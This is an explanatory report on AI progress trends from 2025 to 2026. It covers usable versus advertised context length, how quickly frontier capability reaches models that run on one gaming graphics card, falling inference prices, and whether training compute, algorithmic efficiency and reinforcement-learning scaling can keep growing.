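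In 2025, models' usable context was shorter than their advertised windows, for some models by a very large margin. Epoch AI estimated the longest input at which each model still scored 80% on two tests, one on understanding stories and one on finding a passage in a conversation. The estimate was only 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a window of 10 million. It was about 126,000 out of 200,000 for OpenAI's o3, and about 877,000 out of a million for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

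Epoch estimated that this usable length grew about 3,000-fold a year, with an interval from 200-fold to 20,000-fold. The data cover less than a year, and the highest value is extrapolated because the story test stopped at 192,000 tokens. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, both dated 25 March, differ ninefold in usable length. Usable length also depends heavily on the test. On a harder version of the conversation test, even the June version of Gemini scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

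That harder version is now a standard way to compare models. In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), a long conversation contains several similar requests, such as poems on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. In the version with eight similar requests, or "needles", the model has to tell the right answer from seven near-matches. The table gives the companies' own results. OpenAI's results cover inputs from 512,000 to a million tokens, and the others are for inputs of a million.

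| Model | Date | Score with eight needles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% |

The Anthropic and Google scores come from Buntz's *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window* (2026), which also reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% at 128,000 tokens, three times its score at full length. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), and Willison reports Astra's. Scores didn't rise with every new model. SoylentNews gives Claude Opus 4.7 only 32.2% on MRCR, less than half the score of Opus 4.6, though the two tests may have used different settings.

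In fifteen months, the input length at which the best model exceeded 80% with eight needles rose at least 60-fold, from 8,000 tokens to more than half a million. The test changed slightly in between, but not enough to explain such a difference. Window sizes hardly changed over the same period. They had grown rapidly in 2023 and 2024, when models used long inputs poorly, so the advertised figures alone would suggest that progress stalled in 2025 and 2026, when models became much better at using long inputs.

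Retrieving a passage is still easier than reasoning over a whole text. In OpenAI's GraphWalks test, the input is a long list of connections between points, and the model must name the points a given number of steps from a starting point. GPT-5.5 scored 74% with 256,000 tokens and 45% with a million. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91% and 77%, though it made no progress on the longest MRCR inputs. Gemini 4 Neon reached 95.2% on inputs from 256,000 to a million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

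These tests are artificial and have answers that are easy to check. On LongBench v2, which asks multiple-choice questions about real documents, SubQ Savant scored 68%, compared with 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model can find nearly everything in a text and still misunderstand much of it. aicentral also cites the HELMET benchmark, on which most models got worse at summarising beyond 32,000 tokens.

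### Working around the limit

A model can work on material longer than its window if something else stores the rest. In the oldest method, search, a program keeps the documents in an index and passes the model only the passages that seem relevant. A model can also save notes, such as decisions made and tasks left to do, in a file and read them later.

During long sessions, many systems use compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary before the window fills up. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* describes Anthropic's version. Compaction saves space and money, but a summary may leave out a detail that matters later, and summarizing that summary can lose more. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave its programming tool, Codex, another way to preserve older context and retrieve it when needed.

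Several agents can also divide the work. Gemini 4 Neon can direct smaller Gemini models in parallel, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. With ordinary attention, ten agents that each read a million tokens make about a tenth as many comparisons as one model that reads all 10 million. But no agent can directly compare a passage in its own part with one in another agent's part.

Better context management may raise scores considerably without any change to the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it, and the run cost $26,000. With software that used compaction and preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. The software added both features at once, so the result doesn't show how much compaction contributed.

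Epoch AI has suggested that much longer contexts could let models keep learning after release, by holding their past experience in the window. Current windows are far too short for that. If an agent read and wrote a million tokens every working day, a year's experience would come to about 250 million tokens, which would take up 82,000 GB in the cache from the earlier example. Unless developers greatly reduce the memory per token, such an agent will have to rely mainly on summaries, search and files.

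## How soon does frontier capability become cheap enough to run at home?

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card are about as capable as the best models in the world were 6 to 12 months earlier. Comparisons from 2026 mostly fall in the same range, although home models store far fewer facts than the large models they match on other tests. For people who rent computing instead, the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Running the best model available hasn't become cheaper, because the best models now do more computation for each task.

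### What fits on a gaming card

Companies that release open-weight models publish the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. A model runs fast only if it fits entirely in the graphics card's own memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card at the time of Epoch's study, has 32 GB and cost under $2,500.

The memory a model needs is

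memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + cache + overhead.

The cache stores the keys and values of the text so far, and the overhead is the memory the software needs. Epoch AI allows about 7.1 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2.1 GB for overhead, for a total of 9.2 GB of working memory. The table applies these figures to a model with 32 billion parameters.

| Bits per parameter | Parameters | Working memory | Total | Fits in 32 GB? |
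| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 64 GB | 9.2 GB | 73 GB | No |
| 8 | 32 GB | 9.2 GB | 41 GB | No |
| 4 | 17.3 GB | 9.2 GB | 26.5 GB | Yes |

At 4 bits, the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 has about 40 billion parameters, up from about 27 billion on the previous top card, the 24 GB RTX 4090. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI has never confirmed that figure. If it is right, GPT-4 would need about 970 GB at 4 bits, or about thirty RTX 5090s, plus working memory.

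The estimate of working memory is probably generous. *Multi-Turn Tool Loop* (2026), a small test on an RTX 5090, recorded 16.8 GB in use for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B and 23.9 GB for Google's Gemma 4 31B, both at about 4 bits. But long chains of thought use more memory. If a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens, the cache would take up 16 GB under Epoch's assumptions, lowering the limit from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

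### How developers shrink a model

Companies usually train models with 16 bits per parameter, enough for 65,536 different values. Quantisation rounds each parameter to a shorter number, and 4 bits leave only 16 values. A common method divides the parameters into small groups and gives each group a scale factor s, so that each parameter w becomes

w ≈ s × q, where q is a whole number from −8 to 7.

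If the scale factor s is 0.1, a parameter of 0.34 becomes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Rounding changes a parameter by at most half of s, and the errors partly cancel when the model adds up thousands of products. The scale factors also take up memory, which is partly why Epoch AI counts 0.54 bytes per parameter at 4 bits rather than 0.5. Using fewer bits would let a bigger model fit, but it tends to make the output worse.

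In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a large one. Ordinary text provides only the token that came next, whereas a large model can also provide the probability it assigns to every possible next token, or whole chains of thought that ended in a right answer. Reinforcement learning finds such chains by trial and error, but once a large model has found them, a small one can learn to imitate them with much less compute.

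In January 2025, DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, a technique called distillation. In Epoch's data, this raised Qwen's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from 47% to 62%, the same score OpenAI's o1-mini had reached only four months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, the gain was just 4 points.

A third technique, called mixture of experts, makes a model faster without making it smaller. Each layer has many separate blocks of parameters, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. All 35 billion still have to be in memory, because the next token may use different ones.

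Sparse models are faster because a graphics card has to read every active parameter each time it writes a token. At 4 bits per parameter, a card that reads 1,800 GB a second can write at most about 120 tokens a second with an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 1,100 with a sparse model that has 3 billion active parameters. But the ordinary model makes better use of limited memory. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, 5 points more than the sparse 35B model and the same as a sparse 122-billion-parameter model, which is far too big for a gaming card.

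### How long the lag is

Epoch AI looked for the best open-weight models with up to 28 billion parameters in the RTX 4090 era and up to 40 billion after the RTX 5090 came out. It fitted one straight line to the scores of the record-setting home models and another to the frontier models' scores, then measured the average distance between the lines in months.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
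| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

These four results are not fully independent, because the Intelligence Index included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Epoch also took its scores from existing sources and did not rerun the models quantised to 4 bits on a gaming card. If quantisation lowers scores, the lag for home users is somewhat longer than these results suggest.

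A single model can show very different lags on different tests. Google's Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, scored 43% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as a version of GPT-4 released 16 months earlier. Its LM Arena rating was only 4 points below that of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet version released less than five months earlier. Epoch AI's *Gemma 3 27B* gives it 130 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, level with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released nine months before it.

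The table matches several home models with earlier frontier models.

| Home model | Measure | Score | Earlier model | Score | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | LM Arena | 1,286 | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 1,275 | 12 months |
| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | Epoch index | 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 9 months |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | GPQA Diamond | 74% | o1 (December 2024) | 75% | 7 months |
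| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (February 2026) | Epoch index | 144.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 11 months |
| Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | Intelligence Index | 39 | GPT-5, low effort (August 2025) | 39 | 8 months |

The two 2026 rows need some caution. The Qwen score is for the version that Alibaba runs on its own servers, and its 90% interval is 141 to 151, so that version could be anywhere from slightly worse than o1, from 14 months earlier, to slightly better than GPT-5, from less than 7 months earlier. The Gemini score, from Epoch AI, comes from a later edition of the index, although o3's score differs by only 0.2 points between the two editions. Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at a low effort setting, which is not GPT-5 at its best. Qwen3.5 27B did slightly better, matching GPT-5 at the medium setting.

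Home models have kept improving quickly since Epoch's study. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis called OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B the most intelligent model that could run on a consumer graphics card (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April 2026, it scored about 24 on the index, while Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the same version.

The next big step came on 14 August 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index at the time (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, was one point ahead. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that a model of GLM-5.2's class would run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. On this one index, Qwen3.8 27B nearly reached that class within the same year.

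The number of parameters needed to reach a given score is also falling. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks small models on a Progress Index, which works much like Epoch's index. In November 2026, Nanbeige4.3-33B led with 306 points, ahead of Qwen3.8 27B with 303. K2 Horizon 7B scored 263 with less than a quarter of the parameters of Gemma 4 31B, which scored 254.

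### Do small models hold up on other tests?

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the measured lag. Results from LM Arena, where users ask their own questions, give some support to this because they show the longest lag. But home models were catching up there too, gaining 125 rating points a year compared with 80 for the frontier.

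Factual knowledge is the clearest weakness of models small enough to run at home. Artificial Analysis tests it with AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers. GPT-5 scored −10 at both low and medium effort. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, although both matched GPT-5 on the overall index. The largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30. Facts take up space in a model's parameters, and a longer chain of thought can't recover a fact that isn't there. A search engine would help, but the test doesn't allow one.

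The small models made up for this on agent tasks, where a model has to use tools over many steps. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on a set of these tasks, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at medium effort. So tuning to simple question-and-answer tests can't fully explain the match. The small models were also six to eight months newer, and developers had put a lot of work into agent tasks in the meantime.

In August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna tied at 52 on Artificial Analysis' index. After Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index, Luna scored 37 and Qwen 34, according to its *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna*. If Alibaba had tuned Qwen to the older tests, we would expect it to fall behind on the new ones, but a 3-point gap is small, and a different mix of subjects could also explain it.

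The index changed again in the autumn. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5 includes business projects that span several simulated weeks, as well as 657 office-automation tasks that Artificial Analysis keeps private. Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on this version, against a median of 11 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. Its score fell from 52 to 20 mostly because the tests are harder. Its lead over similar models on a partly private set of tasks suggests that its abilities are real.

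### Open-weight models of any size

Memory limits the size of the models a home user can run, but a company with a server can run much larger open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these were on average four months behind the best closed models on the Epoch index from January to May 2026. The average gap was slightly smaller, about three months, from January 2023 to October 2025.

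The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This threshold is easier to meet when a model's score is less certain. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

The gap in points also supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That was above GPT-5, released eight months earlier, but below Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier.

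The lag may be longer than even six months, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags on two of Epoch's more specialised tests. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks, performing at a level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. It could also build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

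In the other test, models answer questions about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed by about 7 months on this test. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so at the average pace, a seven-month lag amounts to about 36 percentage points.

### The price of a fixed capability

Most people use models over the internet and pay per token, and the token price for any given level of performance has fallen very fast. Epoch AI found falls of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts Epoch's estimates at 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

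Their own estimates are much lower, at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used, which gives the cost of running a whole benchmark. Then they fitted

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(odds of a correct answer) + β₂ × t,

where t is time in years. The second term allows for better models costing more, so β₂ gives the change in cost at a fixed score. A tenfold fall each year means β₂ = −2.3, and a fivefold fall means −1.6.

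| What falls | Period | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per token at equal performance | April 2023 to March 2025 | 10 to 1,000 times |
| Cost of a benchmark at an equal score | April 2024 to late 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| The same, for the highest GPQA Diamond scores | April 2024 to late 2025 | 31 times |
| The same, for the lowest GPQA Diamond scores | April 2024 to late 2025 | 1.7 times |

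The main reason for the difference is that reasoning models write many more tokens. If the price per token falls to a fiftieth but a model uses eight times as many tokens per question, the price per question falls only to about a sixth. Gundlach and colleagues also used data that start a year later, which leaves out the first months after GPT-4, and had many more models per benchmark.

The 5-to-10-fold estimate covers only models that were good value when they came out. Including all models nearly halves the estimated fall. The researchers had only 21 prices for the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, and those data are consistent with no fall. They attribute about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between companies.

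Token counts vary a lot even between models with the same score. In April 2026, four models that scored 42 on the Intelligence Index used between 56 million and 167 million output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The model with the lowest price per token could therefore cost the most per task.

Agents also make the model read more text, because each step usually sends the whole conversation back to it. If every step adds the same amount of text, the model reads n(n + 1)/2 times that amount over n steps. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that Alibaba's largest model went from 14 steps per task to 64 on a test of office work. The formula predicts a 20-fold increase in input tokens, but the actual increase was 15-fold.

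When Artificial Analysis ran Qwen3.8 27B, a small model, through version 5 of its index, the model read 77 tokens for every token it wrote. Each task took 29 minutes and cost $3.53 at a data centre's prices. The price of an RTX 5090 would buy about 700 of these tasks, so renting is cheaper than owning the card for occasional use. Owning a card makes more sense for someone who uses it all day or doesn't want to send private data to a company.

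### Why the best model hasn't become cheaper

The price of reaching a fixed score fell, but the cost of running benchmarks on new models stayed level or rose. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running SWE-bench Verified rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, and for some models a single run cost thousands of dollars.

The formula shows how the price of a fixed score can fall while the price of the best model stays the same. Suppose that multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 makes a model ten times as expensive, and that the best model improves by this much each year. If the price of any fixed score also falls tenfold a year, last year's best score now costs a tenth as much. This year's best model costs the same as last year's did, because the two effects cancel.

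The last few points of performance are especially expensive. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task on the Intelligence Index in July 2026, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point lower and cost $1.04. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21. A user who can accept a slightly weaker model saves most of the money without waiting for prices to fall.

Prices also show how much linear extrapolation depends on the choice of scale. Suppose a task cost $100 last year and costs $10 now. Extending the price in a straight line gives −$80 next year, which overestimates progress if the price instead falls tenfold again, to $1. Over the same period, the number of tasks $100 can buy has risen from 1 to 10. Extending that number in a straight line gives 19 next year, far below the 100 that another tenfold fall in price would allow.

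### What a constant lag implies

If home models are always L months behind, their capability H at time t is

H(t) = F(t − L),

where F is the frontier's capability. Home models then improve at the pace the frontier had L months earlier. When the frontier speeds up, as it did in 2024, home models should speed up too, after a delay.

When the frontier improves faster, the gap in points between it and home models widens even if the lag in time stays the same. According to Epoch AI, the frontier gained 8.3 points a year before April 2024, and at that pace a nine-month lag equals about 6 points. At the later pace of 15.5 points a year, it equals about 12. Someone who looks only at the scores could wrongly conclude that the lag has grown.

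The Epoch index has scores for only a few models that fit on a gaming card, and those in the table weren't necessarily the best of their time.

| Home model | Release | Index score | Points per year since the previous model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-14B | September 2023 | 112.4 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 119.5 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | February 2026 | 144.9 | 16 |

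The home models sped up, but sooner than a constant lag would predict. They gained more than 10 points between June 2024 and March 2025, although the frontier had gained only about 4 between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because they were catching up after the frontier's slow year. Part of the gain may also come from size, since Gemma 2 9B was much smaller than the largest models that 2024 graphics cards could run. The frontier then moved further ahead, and the lag on this index grew from 9 months to 11.

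Even an approximate lag gives a better forecast than a straight line through the early home models. The line through Qwen-14B and Gemma 2 9B gives 135.7 for February 2026, 9 points below Qwen3.5 35B-A3B's score. A nine-month lag gives 147.1, the frontier record set by o3, and a twelve-month lag gives 142.7, the record set by o1. Both are within about 2 points of the actual score. Forecasting from the lag needs no trend line for up to about six months ahead, because the frontier models it relies on already exist.

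With a lag of 6 to 12 months, a home model will match Claude Fable 5 between December 2026 and June 2027. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's index, puts the newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 points, the top of the range Epoch had forecast for a new record in mid-November. A home model would reach that score between May and November 2027, though probably without the same factual knowledge.

These dates depend on companies such as Alibaba and Google continuing to give away strong small models. They are also based only on frontier models that the public can use. The leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety or commercial reasons, and home models trail those systems by more than any of the lags above.

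## Can the inputs behind the growth keep rising?

The computation used to train the largest models has multiplied by 4 to 5 each year since 2010, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that this can continue until 2030. Such steady growth would keep the Epoch Capabilities Index rising at a steady pace. The index would speed up again only if the inputs grew even faster. The inputs probably did grow faster in 2024 and 2025, when companies expanded reinforcement learning (RL) from a very small base.

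### Why multiplying inputs gives a straight line

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. Researchers often assume that capability C depends on the logarithm of effective compute E:

C = a + k × log₁₀ E.

Every tenfold increase in E then adds k points. If physical compute grows by a factor of g each year and efficiency by a factor of h, the index gains k × log₁₀(g × h) points a year. This gain stays the same as long as g and h do, so exponential growth in the inputs gives a straight line on the index.

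Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency grows threefold, and the index gains 14 points. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year, and k is 12.4.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Compared with the example | Index points per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Inputs stay level | 0 |
| 3.7 times | Each doubling takes twice as long | 7 |
| 6.75 times | Half the yearly multiple | 10.3 |
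| 13.5 times | The example | 14 |
| 27 times | Twice the yearly multiple | 17.7 |
| 182 times | Each doubling takes half as long | 28 |

Halving the multiple by which effective compute grows each year would slow progress by only about a quarter, because the pace depends on the logarithm of that multiple. But if companies added the same amount of effective compute every year, progress would slow quickly. Going from one unit to two would add 3.7 points, the next unit 2.2 and the one after that 1.5.

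The value of k is poorly known. Ho and colleagues, who used a formula of this form, estimated it from only 12 models in Meta's Llama families. The formula also leaves out inference compute, and g and h aren't independent. According to Epoch AI, the most useful new methods let developers use more compute, and there is some evidence that finding them takes a lot of compute too.

### How fast the inputs have grown

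The rates below come from Epoch AI. Those for chips and electricity are projections from recent trends.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of the largest models | 4 to 5 times | 5 to 6 months |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | 3 times | 8 months |
| Size of training datasets | 2.7 times | 8 months |
| Total computing power of installed AI chips | 2.3 times | 10 months |
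| Electricity demand of frontier AI | 2.1 times | 11 months |

At a growth rate of four times a year, training compute increases about 1,000-fold in five years. The companies don't publish their figures, so outsiders can't be certain whether 2026 models are still on this trend. Outside guesses put Claude Mythos Preview at about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be roughly on trend, but they are based on estimates of Anthropic's total chip supply.

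*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Mythos cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. Anthropic may not be able to repeat such an increase soon. In the example above, a one-off fivefold increase in compute adds about 9 points, and the index then rises at its old pace from that higher level.

Training compute doesn't rise with every flagship model either. GPT-5 probably took less of it than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-4.5 had undergone a very large amount of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. By 2025, extra RL improved a model far more per dollar than extra pretraining, because companies had done so little RL until then. OpenAI could therefore start from a smaller model and add RL. A smaller model also produces practice attempts for RL more quickly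 and costs less to offer to the public.

GPT-5 scored about 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the index despite using less training compute, because better methods and longer chains of thought more than made up for the difference. This was possible only while RL used little compute, so it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

### How fast are methods improving?

Estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 3 times a year to 60, mostly because they measure different things.

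| Growth per year | What it measures | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 3 times | Fall in the compute needed to predict text equally well | 2012 to 2023 |
| About 6 times | Rise in capability that compute doesn't explain (Ho and colleagues) | Up to 2025 |
| 16 to 60 times | Fall in the smallest compute that reached a given Intelligence Index score | 2023 to 2025 |

The lowest estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from RL. Ho and colleagues instead worked out how much capability each model's training compute should have given it and counted the rest as efficiency. This method includes gains from RL, but the result depends heavily on k. When they directly compared the compute of similarly capable models, their estimates ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10.

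The highest estimate uses a similar direct comparison on newer models. The median across scores is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average is close to 60, though individual scores give factors from 2 to 30,000. This method measures how quickly others catch up. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because followers know the result is possible and can train on the leader's output.

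The leader may also have used more compute than it needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about a week after xAI's Grok 3, reached a similar score with much less compute, and methods had not improved enough in that week to explain the difference.

Some of the measured gain in training efficiency only shifts compute from training to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40 times a year. But the newer model produces such long reasoning that it costs more to run, even at a similar price per token.

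Efficiency can also differ greatly between companies at the same time. The start-up Magic claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it needs 15 times less compute than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and 127 times less than DeepSeek V4 Pro, to predict text equally well. These are the company's own figures, and a model can do well on such a test partly because its training data resemble the test data. But if the figures are even roughly right, an estimate of yearly progress could change tenfold depending on which models are compared.

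A rough calculation makes the high estimates more plausible for the period since 2024. The index gained 8.3 points a year before April 2024. If compute was growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold at the time, a tenfold increase in effective compute added 7.3 points. At that rate, the later pace of 15.5 points a year requires effective compute to grow about 130-fold a year, with efficiency growing 29-fold. But this calculation counts every gain that didn't come from training compute as efficiency, including gains from longer chains of thought.

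### How well OpenAI's base models predict text

A base model is a model that has been through pretraining but not RL. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave scores for its base models since GPT-3.5. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token i),

where N is the number of tokens in the test and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI tested its models on parts of its internal code that it had kept out of their training.

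| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token, e^(−L) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model behind OpenAI's recent mathematics results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| An unreleased model | 0.732 | 48% |

The unreleased model's score comes from 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). Microsoft has since tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same data and reported 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

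Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's released models. It fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same. The Epoch index rose by about 27 points between those two models, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from RL and reasoning.

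The break in 2026 may partly be an artefact of how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it switched to a method that produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its later models look worse than they should compared with GPT-4, which would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the speed-up. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens would solve the problem.

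Even if the break is real, it may be a one-off. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of research results at once. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research.

If gw is right, averaging over the slow and fast periods makes more sense. The ~0.76 model probably shares its pretraining with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. From GPT-4 to that date, log-perplexity fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the recent pace. Other companies' records will help settle the question. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to the curve Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

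As with other measures, whether progress in log-perplexity looks linear depends on the scale. Some code is impossible to predict, so the loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.6, the distance to it has nearly halved since GPT-4, from 0.31 to 0.16, but if it is 0.3, the distance has shrunk by only a quarter. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in capability as models approach the floor.

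### Was the speed-up a one-off?

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) makes the best-developed case that the post-2024 pace is temporary. In OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 on a school mathematics competition, using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning (RL) compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic compute axis, the line for RL is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute.

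Companies could afford such multiples because they started with so little RL. In the table, pretraining costs 1 unit.

| Cost of RL | Total training cost | Increase over the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row has ten times as much RL as the one before and, according to Ord, brings about the same gain. But the first step raises the total training cost by 9%, while the last multiplies it by nine. Ord estimates that companies had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would bring a gain comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it would take about five years of the world's electricity. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before increasing RL became expensive.

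RL may well have become expensive in 2026, but the Epoch index had not slowed by June. Ord assumed that the growth of pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's base models improved quickly again soon after he wrote. Gains from pretraining may have replaced gains from RL. That would also explain why such a sharp fall in loss didn't make the index rise faster.

His exchange rates are also uncertain, because they describe particular training methods and companies are looking for more efficient ones. He didn't know how much RL went into GPT-5 and inferred a tenfold increase from its results. Extra inference compute also can't always replace better training. In METR's tests, GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of about 10 minutes no matter how many tokens it used, while GPT-5 reached tasks of more than two hours.

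Falling prices also make long chains of thought more affordable. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath fell roughly threefold between April and December 2025, as the tokens needed dropped from 43 million to about 5 million.

The safety organisation Redwood Research states its view in the title of *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. A reader commenting on it suggests checking whether the cost of using a model for METR's tasks doubles faster than their length. If a task that takes a person twice as long also costs twice as much to do with a model, the model hasn't become more expensive relative to a person. If costs rise faster than that, the longest tasks will eventually be too expensive to give to a model.

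Some people expect RL to produce a large jump once companies have better practice tasks, because much of the RL so far has used poor ones. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* argues that better tasks are unlikely to lift progress far above the trend. If so, another acceleration is less likely, but the present pace could still continue.

### What could run short by 2030

The largest training runs are growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that a single frontier run used about 2.5% of installed computing power. If training compute grows fourfold a year and installed power 2.3-fold, that share reaches 40% after five years. Only two companies could then train such models at once, and little computing power would be left for users. If training compute grows fivefold a year, one run would need more chips than the world has by then. Longer runs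 or faster chip production would delay this limit, but training compute can't outgrow the chip supply for long after 2030.

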